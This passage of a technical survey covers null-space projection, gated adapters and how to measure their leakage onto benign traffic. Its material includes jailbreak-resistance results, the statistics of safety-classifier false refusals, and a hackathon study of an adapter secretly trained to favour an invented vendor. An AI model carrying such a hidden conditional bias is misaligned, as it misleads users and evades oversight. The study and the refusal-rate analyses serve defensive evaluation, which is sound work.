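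Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, attribute the problem more to the approximate null space. With so many sampled facts, usually every direction is used by at least some of them, so no exact null space exists and each correction slightly disturbs the preserved facts. Across 2,000 corrections, the disturbance they measured grew and often exceeded MEMIT's. These findings are compatible, since the leakage in the formula above depends on both the eigenvalues and the size of the update. When the cutoff excludes only a few dozen directions, limiting the leakage depends mostly on the size penalty.

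BetaEdit adds a penalty on changes to the preserved facts and recomputes the projection every 1,000 corrections, so that it also avoids the directions used by earlier corrections. After 10,000 corrections to Llama 3, made one at a time, the new answer was the model's top choice for 73.2% of corrected facts, compared with 0% for AlphaEdit. But even with BetaEdit, the share of unrelated facts that the model got right fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. On the older model GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 82.6% on corrected facts, close to BetaEdit's 86.0%.

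Suresh and Hariharan's independent replication, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), confirmed the main results at 2,000 corrections. At 5,000, Llama 3 ranked the new answer above the old one for only 49% of corrected facts, about the same as guessing between the two. At 10,000, the figure was back up to 69%, and on GPT-J it rose from 48% to 98%. They couldn't say whether this recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation, so it is unclear exactly how many corrections AlphaEdit can handle before it fails.

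Other successors keep the projection and adapt it to long series of edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) mentions EvoEdit, which lets the null space change as edits accumulate, and LOKI, which works without a memory of past edits.

### AlphaSteer

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, applied null-space projection to refusals. Earlier researchers had found that adding a fixed vector r to a model's hidden states makes it refuse, but it then refuses harmless requests too. AlphaSteer adds a vector that depends on the hidden state:

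h ← h + λΔPh

Here λ is a fixed strength. Sheng and colleagues compute P from the hidden states at the last token of benign prompts, then fit Δ by least squares so that ΔPh is close to r on harmful prompts.

Every harmful prompt has the same target, so the solution has the form ΔP = raᵀ for some vector a. This is in effect a rank-one adapter that adds r scaled by a · h. The scalar a · h acts as a gate because it is near 0 on benign prompts and near 1 on harmful ones. But it is a linear score with no threshold, so it can go above 1 or below 0.

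The table compares AlphaSteer with adding r to everything and with CAST, which adds a refusal vector only when a similarity score passes a threshold. "Attacks resisted" is an average over seven ways of disguising 100 harmful questions. The general score averages two mathematics tests, an instruction-following test, and the share of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Method | Attacks resisted | General score |
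|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 48.0% | 67.1 |
| | r added to everything | 100% | 29.1 |
| | CAST | 80.6% | 30.2 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | base | 20.6% | 77.6 |
| | r added to everything | 100% | 19.7 |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 30.1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | base | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| | r added to everything | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 25.3 |
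| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 62.4 |

CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its threshold rule mistook the problems for harmful prompts. A hard gate that opens on the wrong inputs can therefore do far more damage than an adapter that always runs but nearly cancels out. Better gates may reverse this result. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a gate that sets the steering strength for each token balanced safety and ability better than AlphaSteer on three models, with the widest margin on Qwen 2.5 7B.

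AlphaSteer leaked slightly on benign inputs. With it, all three models answered between 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points fewer of the safe prompts that sound dangerous. One possible reason is its cutoff, which treats a fixed percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. The update can therefore always act along the corresponding directions, even when benign prompts make noticeable use of them. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the same constraint to models that take images as well as text.

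### Unlearning without a router

A developer with many adapters usually needs a router, a gate that chooses among them for each input. All the adapters then have to stay in memory, and the router adds computation to every request. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) remove the router by keeping the adapters from interfering with one another. They train a LoRA to recognize the material to be forgotten, then subtract the LoRA from the base weights. After training each adapter, they record the main input directions it uses and bar later adapters from using them. They can then merge all the adapters into one set of weights.

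They tested this on a small image classifier that had to forget one class of image after another. The table shows its accuracy on the classes it should keep and on those it should forget. Before any forgetting, its accuracy was 60.4%.

| Classes to forget | Method | Kept classes | Forgotten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | adapters merged without the constraint | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| | router | 59.8% | 51.2% |
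| | orthogonal adapters, merged | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| 30 | adapters merged without the constraint | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| | router | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| | orthogonal adapters, merged | 58.1% | 53.8% |

The merged orthogonal adapters kept nearly as much accuracy as the router while requiring only a single model to be run. However, after 30 requests the classifier still recognized more than half the images it should have forgotten, which suggests that much of the accuracy was preserved because the adapters did very little. The result for five classes is more encouraging. The adapted layer has only 64 input directions, and each adapter can take up four of them. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that by about the sixteenth class, a shortage of free directions was limiting further forgetting.

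Adapters that are orthogonal to each other don't necessarily cancel out on benign inputs. The rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but both act on the benign state (1, 1, 0), since each has a dot product of 1 with it. To prevent that, the projection would have to make each new adapter orthogonal to benign states as well as to earlier adapters.

### Removing directions or shrinking them

Similar projections can protect a model's refusals when someone fine-tunes it for an ordinary task. Here the adapter teaches the model that task and should change nothing when a request is harmful.

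Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, compared a hard projection with a softer correction. They fine-tuned two models to follow detailed instructions, using 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, and then tried to repair the adapters. Both corrections start from the difference between the weights of the safety-trained model and those of its earlier version without safety training. They treat the main directions of this difference as safe. SafeLoRA, the hard method, projects the adapter onto those directions in selected layers. CSULoRA keeps the part of the adapter that lies within them on both the input and output sides, and shrinks the other parts by a factor of

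1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

E is the sum of the squared entries in the part being shrunk, and E_ref is the same sum for the safe part plus 5% of the total. Suppose the sum is 10 for the safe part, 5 for each of the two mixed parts, and 80 for the part outside the safe directions on both sides. E_ref is then 15, each mixed part shrinks to 75% of its size, and the outside part shrinks to 16%.

| Model | Adapter | Harmful requests answered | Instruction following |
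|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 2.7% | 73.6% |
| | ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| | SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% |
| | CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| | ordinary LoRA | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| | SafeLoRA | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| | CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8% |

The contrast on Llama is weaker evidence for shrinking than it looks, because SafeLoRA corrects only layers that meet a threshold, while CSULoRA corrects every adapted layer. SafeLoRA, the hard method, may have failed on Llama because it left too many layers uncorrected. On Gemma, where SafeLoRA worked, the two methods had similar results. Yang and colleagues' test of different cutoffs is cleaner evidence that hard projection can sacrifice the intended change, because it varied only the cutoff.

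Shrinking also has a drawback, because whatever remains of an unwanted part can still have an effect. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say their method gives no formal guarantee of safe behavior. Both corrections also assume that one set of safe directions suits every adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found that the corrections needed for adapters from different subject areas point in almost unrelated directions.

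A projection can also act on the adapter's output. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the output of BA by a fixed matrix that removes the main directions of the base layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts and their safe answers. This keeps the adapter from adding anything along those directions, but it doesn't make the adapter inactive. If those directions span the first two of three dimensions, the matrix turns an added vector of (0.4, 0.3, 2) into (0, 0, 2), even on one of the harmful prompts.

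### Matching the base model on benign examples

Instead of restricting the weights, a developer can penalize changes to the model's predictions during training:

loss = error on targeted examples + β × average divergence on benign examples

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the base model's probability p(v) for each possible next token v with the adapted model's probability q(v):

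KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the adapted model's is zero only when the two sets are identical. If the base model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an adapter that changes them to 0.5 and 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.02, while one that changes them to 0.1 and 0.9 produces 0.75. The benign examples don't need correct answers, because the base model's probabilities serve as the targets.

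An adapter with low divergence can still change the chosen word when the top two words have close probabilities, just as a barely open gate can. Changing their probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 gives a divergence of only 0.0008.

Training with such a penalty also tends to leave some leakage. Yang and colleagues show that for a small update the divergence is approximately

½ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

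where F_ij measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight in row i and column j. Because the update is squared, the first small change costs almost nothing. Suppose a single weight change δ affects both groups of inputs, and the loss is (δ − 1)² + βδ². The minimum is at δ = 1/(1 + β), so a β of 9 leaves a tenth of the change in place, and no finite β removes it all.

Yang and colleagues penalize this approximation instead of the divergence itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about divergence penalties. They estimated F from 1,000 MMLU questions and made 1,000 corrections to Llama 3. The model then preferred the right answer for 75.7% of neighboring facts, compared with 72.2% when every weight had the same penalty and 73.3% with AlphaEdit. All three methods succeeded on more than 99% of the corrections.

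What the penalty protects depends on the choice of benign examples. Training on English exam questions gives little assurance about how the adapter will behave on Hindi conversations, computer code or very long documents. Benign examples that closely resemble targeted inputs are especially useful, because the adapter is most likely to affect benign inputs of that kind. Training also usually measures the divergence on fixed text, but when the model generates its own text, one changed word can lead to a context unlike any of the examples.

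Projection generalizes from its examples differently than a divergence penalty does. If a projected update has no effect on a set of hidden states, it has no effect on any weighted sum of them, so projection protects all of those sums as well as the sampled states. A divergence penalty gives no such guarantee. However, projection protects those sums even when they come from targeted inputs, and the update then can't change the model's behavior on those inputs at that layer. A divergence penalty allows training to use several layers together to separate such inputs from benign ones. It also allows changes to hidden states that don't affect the predictions, which projection would prevent.

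### From sampled states to the whole model

An exact null space can be a sign that the sample is too small. If a layer's input has 4,096 dimensions and the developer records 300 states, at least 3,796 directions will appear unused. The next benign prompt will probably use some of them. A larger sample is more realistic, but the exact null space then usually disappears, as Liu and colleagues found. In either case, the formula limits only the average change on the sample, and the change on a single unusual input can be much larger.

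The sample also has to cover the tokens where the adapter acts. AlphaSteer's projection is computed from the last token of each prompt. If its matrix also acts while the model is writing an answer, nothing in the construction limits its effect on the states at those later tokens.

With several adapted layers, the result for one layer carries over to the next only if the cancellation is exact. If every adapted layer adds exactly zero to every token of a sampled prompt, the layer-by-layer argument for Activated LoRA applies, and the whole network matches the base model. Suppose instead that a small residual in the first layer changes the state entering the second from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0.1). The second layer's row of (0, 0, 2) now adds 0.2, where it would have added nothing to the original state. Later layers can enlarge or shrink this change, and one layer's eigenvalues don't show which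 will happen.

Within a conversation, even the adapter's intended effects can carry over to unrelated questions through attention. If a user asks about weapons and then about cooking, the tokens of the cooking question attend to states that the adapter changed, so their own states may differ from any found in a sample of cooking questions asked separately.

AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model's design. It failed on Gemma 2, which preferred the new answer for only 45% of corrected facts and whose score on neighboring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the cause is a normalization step, which rescales the layer's output after the edited matrix and breaks the assumption that the update is added unchanged to the hidden state. That could explain why the corrections failed, but it can't by itself explain the damage to neighboring facts. If the update had added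 exactly zero for those facts, the normalization step would have received the same input as before.

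## Measuring leakage onto benign traffic

Most of the gates and projections described so far have no guarantee that covers every benign input, so developers have to measure how often the adapter acts where it shouldn't. The result depends on what they count and how many queries they test. A leak too rare to appear in a test of 10,000 prompts can still reach thousands of people a day.

### Four places to measure

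The easiest measurement is the share of benign inputs on which the gate opens, since it requires only a log of gate values and no second run of the model. For a soft gate, the developer records the average and highest values. Using a cutoff for "open" can hide leakage. If a soft gate sits at 0.2 on every prompt and the developer counts only values above 0.5, they will count no openings, although the adapter changes every token.

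A developer can instead run the base model and the adapted model on the same text and compare their hidden states or next-token probabilities. For hidden states, a simple measure is the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. For next-token probabilities, the usual measure is again the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the adapted model's, which is in nats if computed with natural logarithms.

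Developers usually report the average KL divergence per token, which can mislead in two ways. An adapter that shifts one prompt in a thousand by 5 nats and leaves the rest unchanged has an average of 0.005, the same as one that shifts every prompt by 0.005. Reporting the highest values as well as the average would separate these cases. Small divergences also add up over an answer. If the average is 0.005 per token on text written by the base model, the total over a 500-token answer is 2.5 nats, so a typical answer from the base model is about 12 times less likely under the adapted one.

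The third measurement is the share of prompts whose answer changes. Comparing the exact text counts harmless rewording as leakage, so developers often compare one feature, such as whether the model refused. Detecting that feature introduces errors. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked a program that searches for stock refusal phrases. Of the 67 responses the program flagged, 63 were refusals, and the other four contained the phrase in the middle of a real answer. All 54 flagged responses that began with such a phrase were refusals. Four false alarms matter little when refusals are common, but they could outnumber the true cases when leaks are rare. Checking only flagged responses also doesn't reveal how many refusals the program missed.

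Finally, a developer can compare scores on standard tasks, which can expose damage that nobody thought to look for, as CLEAR's fall on MMLU did. But gains and losses cancel in a score. If an adapter breaks 40 correct answers on a 1,000-question test and fixes 38 wrong ones, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, although at least 78 answers changed.

### Comparing with the base model

The most efficient way to compare the two models is to run both on the same prompts and count only those where the results differ. Suppose the base model refuses 200 of 10,000 benign prompts and the adapted model refuses 230. If each model had been tested on a separate random sample, the gap of 30 would be only about 1.5 times the standard error, which could easily be chance. With shared prompts, the developer might find that 35 prompts went from answered to refused and 5 went the other way. The gap is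 still 30, but the standard error is now √40, or about 6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

McNemar's test makes this exact. Let b be the number of prompts that changed in one direction and c the number that changed in the other. If the adapter had no effect on refusals, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven:

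p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

CLEAR raised refusals of safe prompts on Llama from 7 of 250 (2.8%) to 12 of 250 (4.8%). Even if no prompt went from refused to answered, the p-value would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06. A test with 250 prompts can barely detect a leak that adds two percentage points to the refusal rate.

A comparison also needs a measure of how often the base model's own decisions change between runs. Chat models normally pick words at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on one prompt often differ. If the base model's refusal decision changes between runs on 1.2% of prompts, and the base and adapted models disagree on 1.5%, most of the disagreement isn't leakage. Always choosing the most likely word removes this randomness but not the rounding differences described earlier. *Obscura Qwen3.6 27B* reports that, at this setting, one of 47 tool-use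 decisions flipped between two ways of running the same model.

Choosing the most likely word can also hide rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A leak could be just as rare among the answers to a single prompt, so a developer who tests one answer per prompt measures how often leaks occur but not which prompts can produce them.

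### What a test without leaks rules out

Suppose a developer tests n benign queries, drawn independently from real traffic, and sees no leaks. If the true leakage rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 10,000 clean queries, the limit is 0.03%. A service that receives 10 million queries a day could therefore have up to 3,000 leaks a day and still be consistent with the test. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean queries.

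A few leaks don't make the test useless, but they raise the limit:

| Leaks in 10,000 queries | 95% upper limit | Leaks per 10 million queries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.047% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.063% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.105% | 10,500 |

These limits assume that the developer notices every leak. If the detector catches only half of them, the limit for a clean test doubles.

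For the same reason, "no statistically significant increase" is a weak statement about leakage, and an upper limit would be much more informative. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* uses this phrase about refusals of ordinary users after the company added classifiers to block weapons requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, gives the earlier system's refusal rate as 0.38%, which would be 38,000 refusals a day at 10 million daily queries.

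### Related prompts and long conversations

The formula counts independent queries, and test prompts are often variations on one another. Suppose a developer writes 200 templates and fills in each one 50 times. If a gate stays closed on one version of a template, it will probably stay closed on the others, so the 10,000 prompts carry less information than 10,000 separate ones. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

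1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The test is then worth about 930 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.32%. If versions of a template always gave the same result, the test would be worth 200 prompts and the limit would be 1.5%.

When a test finds leaks, the developer can estimate the uncertainty in the leak rate with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups of related prompts at random and recalculates the rate each time. *BioFirewall* (2026) did this for models that judged whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences (interval 32.7% to 42.6%), and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% (interval 4.2% to 9.4%).

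Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no benign requests, so its interval was 0% to 0%. That is an artifact of the method, because resampling data that contains no refusals can never produce a refusal. Even if all 844 records in the test had been benign and independent, the upper limit would still have been 0.36%.

Developers should measure leakage per conversation as well as per turn. If a gate wrongly opens on 0.1% of turns and its errors are independent, about 3% of 30-turn conversations will contain a leak. Real errors tend to cluster, since a nurse who asks about drug overdoses will ask several such questions in a row. Fewer conversations will then be affected, but each will contain more leaks. Measurements should also include the turns after a false activation, because text generated with the adapter active stays in the context.

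Long prompts can cause more serious trouble. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes (small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on ordinary coding requests, first alone and then surrounded by enough code to bring the average length above 900,000 tokens.

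| How the probe combines its token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted average over the prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| highest single tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |

A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens is more likely to make a mistake on a longer prompt, because each token is another chance for error. Averaging over the whole prompt avoids this, but a short attack then has almost no effect on the result. The compromise in the last row worked fairly well. A token-by-token gate, like that of Ma and colleagues, has the same problem with long inputs as the probe in the middle row, and a developer who tested it only on short prompts would miss this.

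### When targeted requests are rare

Suppose that one query in 100,000 is targeted, and that a gate opens on 95% of targeted queries and 0.1% of benign ones. Among 10 million queries:

| | Queries | Gate opens |
|---|---|---|
| targeted | 100 | 95 |
| benign | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the activations are correct. On a balanced test with 1,000 queries of each kind, the same gate would produce about 950 correct activations and one false activation, so about 99.9% would be correct. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same problem for governments that filter internet traffic. When the false-positive rate equals or exceeds the share of traffic they are looking for, much or nearly all of what they block is innocent.

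For half of the activations to be correct, the false activation rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Confirming that rate would take about 315,000 clean test queries.

A gate may still be worth using when only a low share of its activations are correct. In this example, 99.9% of benign queries are unaffected. If the adapter only makes answers somewhat more cautious, stopping 95 weapons requests might justify affecting 10,000 benign queries. It might not if the adapter refuses outright or inserts a corrected fact into unrelated answers.

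A second check can reduce false activations. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that uses little compute examines every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, but the full system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal. If the probe had controlled an adapter directly, the adapter would have run on more than a hundred times as many queries as the system flagged.

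### Building the test set

A developer can estimate the overall leakage rate only from a random sample of real traffic. But most real queries are nothing like the targeted ones, so a sample of 10,000 might contain only a handful on which the gate is likely to fail. The developer therefore also needs to test near misses, which are benign queries that resemble targeted ones.

*XSTest* (2023) is a small, handmade set of this kind for refusals, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. As *CourtGuard* (2026) describes them, the safe prompts use alarming words innocently, as in "kill a process" (stop a running program), and have unsafe counterparts with similar wording. A gate that responds only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts in such a pair alike and get one of them wrong. *CourtGuard* also warns that people and automated judges sometimes mark the safe prompts as dangerous because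 of the alarming words, so a developer should check disputed labels by hand.

*XSTest* can show that a gate confuses certain kinds of prompt, but not how often this happens in everyday traffic. If a model refuses none of the 250 safe prompts, the 3/n upper limit on its refusal rate is 1.2%, but that limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

Scoring rules can hide leakage too. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines results on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts into one error rate, so a model that refuses 20 safe prompts gets the same 4.4% as one that carries out 20 unsafe requests. The paper also uses FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and scores full answers and safe partial answers equally. An adapter that turned every full answer into a safe partial one would leave that score unchanged,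 even though users would get less help.

Near misses can produce far more errors than other questions on the same subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on 1.50% of MMLU's chemistry questions but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.71% of benign cybersecurity questions and 11.48% of benign conversations about security. The rates in that last category are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests it held only 61 conversations. If so, 11.48% is seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 22%.

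To combine such figures, a developer multiplies each group's leakage rate by its share of real traffic and adds the results. If near misses make up 1% of traffic and leak 10% of the time, while everything else leaks 0.05% of the time, the total is about 0.10% + 0.05% = 0.15%. Two-thirds of the leaks then come from near misses, although a random sample of 10,000 queries would include only about 100 of them. Kramár and colleagues considered false alarms on near misses less harmful than those on ordinary traffic, and gave the latter 25 times as much weight when choosing thresholds.

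Leakage should be tested separately in each language. A gate trained on English prompts may give unpredictable scores on Hindi ones, and a refusal detector that searches for "I cannot" will miss a refusal in Hindi. Translating the same benign prompts into each language lets the developer attribute any difference in results to language instead of subject. The test should also include real queries from speakers of each language, who may ask about different things.

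The developer can measure leakage on unseen topics by leaving whole subjects out of the gate's training data and testing on them later. Kramár and colleagues did something similar with ordinary traffic. They chose thresholds using only prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts. A threshold tuned on the test topics would probably have performed better in the test than in use.

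### A test with six invented vendors

A small leak is hard to measure without knowing how often the model would give the same answer if there were no leak. *r2_data* (bookxd, 2026), by two hackathon participants called Georg and Jonas, avoids this problem by inventing the subject matter. They trained a LoRA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to recommend Quillory, one of six invented software vendors, when the user works in a regulated industry such as banking or healthcare. A model choosing among the six with no preference should pick Quillory 16.7% of the time. A program can score each answer by looking for the vendor's name, without another model as judge.

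The adapter has no separate gate, so training has to build the condition into the weights. An effect on users who are in unregulated industries or mention no industry is leakage. Georg and Jonas started from 59 prompts, changed one detail in each to create the other versions, and compared the versions with McNemar's test. They also trained a control adapter without any loyalty, which bookxd describes in *c0_matched*.

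| Detail in the prompt | Loyal adapter | Control adapter |
|---|---|---|
| no industry | picks Quillory 79.7% of the time | 17.2% |
| unregulated industry | 37.3 points lower | 3.4 points lower |
| regulated industry used in training | 1.7 points lower | 1.7 points lower |
| regulated industry not used in training | 5.2 points lower | 5.2 points higher |

The adapter learned the condition backwards. It favors Quillory by default and recommends it less often only when the user names an unregulated industry. Even then, it picks Quillory about 42% of the time. The 37.3-point drop is 22 of 59 prompts, and its p-value of 0.00003 is consistent with the adapter ceasing to recommend Quillory on 25 prompts and starting to on 3.

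Testers often check for a condition by comparing targeted prompts with neutral ones. Here that comparison shows a difference of only 1.7 points, so a tester might conclude that the adapter has no condition. A tester who compared only regulated with unregulated industries would find the condition but might miss the 63-point leak on neutral prompts. Comparing the neutral prompts with the known rate of one in six makes the leak obvious.

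Average KL divergence would not have revealed this leakage either. On benign traffic, the loyal adapter averaged 0.0803 nats, slightly lower than the control's 0.0881. Both adapters were trained with a penalty on this divergence. A similar adapter trained without the penalty reached 0.845. The penalty limited the average change on general text but did little to stop the loyal adapter from recommending Quillory to the wrong users.

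The control matters because ordinary features of a prompt can produce large effects. Adding a clause that hints at one vendor's advertised strength moved that vendor's share by up to 41.5 points in a model with no loyalty. The untuned base model can't serve as the control because it has no information about what the invented vendors offer. However, the control trained for 232 steps, compared with 1,157 for the loyal adapter, so some of the difference between them could come from the amount of training.

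Georg and Jonas also report that one in three training runs of the control produced a "significant" condition where none existed. This is not very surprising, because with five comparisons per adapter, each with up to a 5% chance of a false positive, up to 23% of harmless adapters would show at least one. Developers should correct for the number of comparisons, and should repeat the training before making a claim about a training method. If they only want to know whether one finished adapter leaks, they can test it on more prompts instead of repeating the training.

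Repeating the training with different data changed the pattern. In *r2_rep*, bookxd describes an adapter trained for the same number of steps on about a fifth as many conversations, each repeated. It picked Quillory 59.3% of the time when the prompt named no industry and 16.9 percentage points more often when the prompt named a regulated industry from training. The leak was still large, but a standard test would now detect the condition's effect. The study used one base model, one invented scenario and 59 prompts, so it can't show which pattern is more common. It is a good template for a leakage test, and a developer could run a larger version for little money.

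### Rates in deployed classifiers

Companies rarely publish leakage rates for gated adapters, but some publish figures for safety classifiers, which do the same job of deciding when to intervene. Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates on real traffic for four versions of Anthropic's weapons classifier:

| System | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|
| separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% |
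| one classifier that reads both | 0.038% |
| small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% |

They measured the last of these from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which the system scores live queries without acting on the result. At 10 million queries a day, 0.05% is 5,000 queries a day.

These rates include correct refusals, which the paper doesn't report separately, so the false-positive rates are somewhat lower. If weapons requests are as rare as one in 100,000, nearly all the refusals are mistakes. For the first two systems, the researchers set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The actual rates on Anthropic's traffic were 0.073% and 0.038%. A threshold tuned on public data can therefore give a refusal rate in production that is off by more than a factor of two, and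 the size of the error can differ between classifiers.

A developer may deliberately choose a much broader gate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic, and that an August update cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which changed the set of requests the safeguards target. Both percentages are relative, so nobody outside the company can tell from them how many benign queries the safeguards still affect.

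According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, such safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so diversion may not have caused their lower pass rate.

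### Rates too small to sample

Testing 3 million queries to establish a limit of one in a million is feasible for a gate that computes one score per prompt, but it takes far more work if each test requires two full answers and a judge. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behavior is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no examples of it, so the sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

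Importance sampling avoids this problem by making the rare event common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to some prompt once in 1,000 tries, and an altered version gives the same bad answers once in five. Each bad answer is 200 times too common in the altered version, so it counts as 1/200. If we draw 500 samples from the altered version, about 100 will be bad answers, and the estimate is 100 × (1/200) / 500, or 0.001. In practice, the software calculates a separate weight for each answer by dividing its probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one.

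Angell and colleagues made the altered version by adding a vector to the model's hidden states that pushes it toward harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. To study leakage, a developer could try using the model with the adapter at full strength as the altered version. But the method estimates the probability for one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change that probability by several orders of magnitude.

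Splitting estimates the probability of a rare input as a product of several larger probabilities. For example, if 10% of benign prompts have a gate score above some level, and 10% of those score above a higher level, six such steps reach one in a million. Estimating each step might take a few thousand prompts. The hard part is finding enough realistic prompts that score above the earlier levels.

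Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generate artificial hidden states from a distribution fitted to real ones instead of searching for prompts. They compared this method with three older ones on language models of one, two and four layers, estimating the probability that a particular token is the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs.

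Two of the older methods search for inputs that trigger the event. For the rarest events, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The third recombines parts of real hidden states as if they were independent, and it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and its estimates were sometimes far too low. They trace some of these underestimates to a poor match between the fitted distribution and the real one at its extremes, where rare events occur.

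The method that overestimates is better for a developer who wants to promise a low leakage rate, because its errors make the promise weaker than necessary rather than false. But even the probabilities treated as true in this test were uncertain at the low end, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how accurate these methods would be on a gate in a large model.

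Another approach extrapolates from a modest test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more queries. The test set must be large enough to show how the highest probabilities behave, and its queries must be representative of later ones. They stop being representative when traffic changes, and they are unrepresentative from the start if a whole category of prompts is missing, which no estimator can correct for.

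## How gates fail after deployment and under attack

A developer tests a gate with one base model, one sample of traffic, one number format and one set of other adapters. Any of these can change after deployment, and some users may try to make the gate fail. Even if the gate's weights and threshold stay the same, its leakage can rise fifteenfold or its detection of targeted inputs can halve.

### A fixed gate on an updated model

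The most detailed evidence comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, in which Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim studied probes that flag harmful prompts. These probes make the same decision as a hard gate, although they don't control adapters. Flagging a benign prompt corresponds to leakage, and passing a harmful one to a missed activation.

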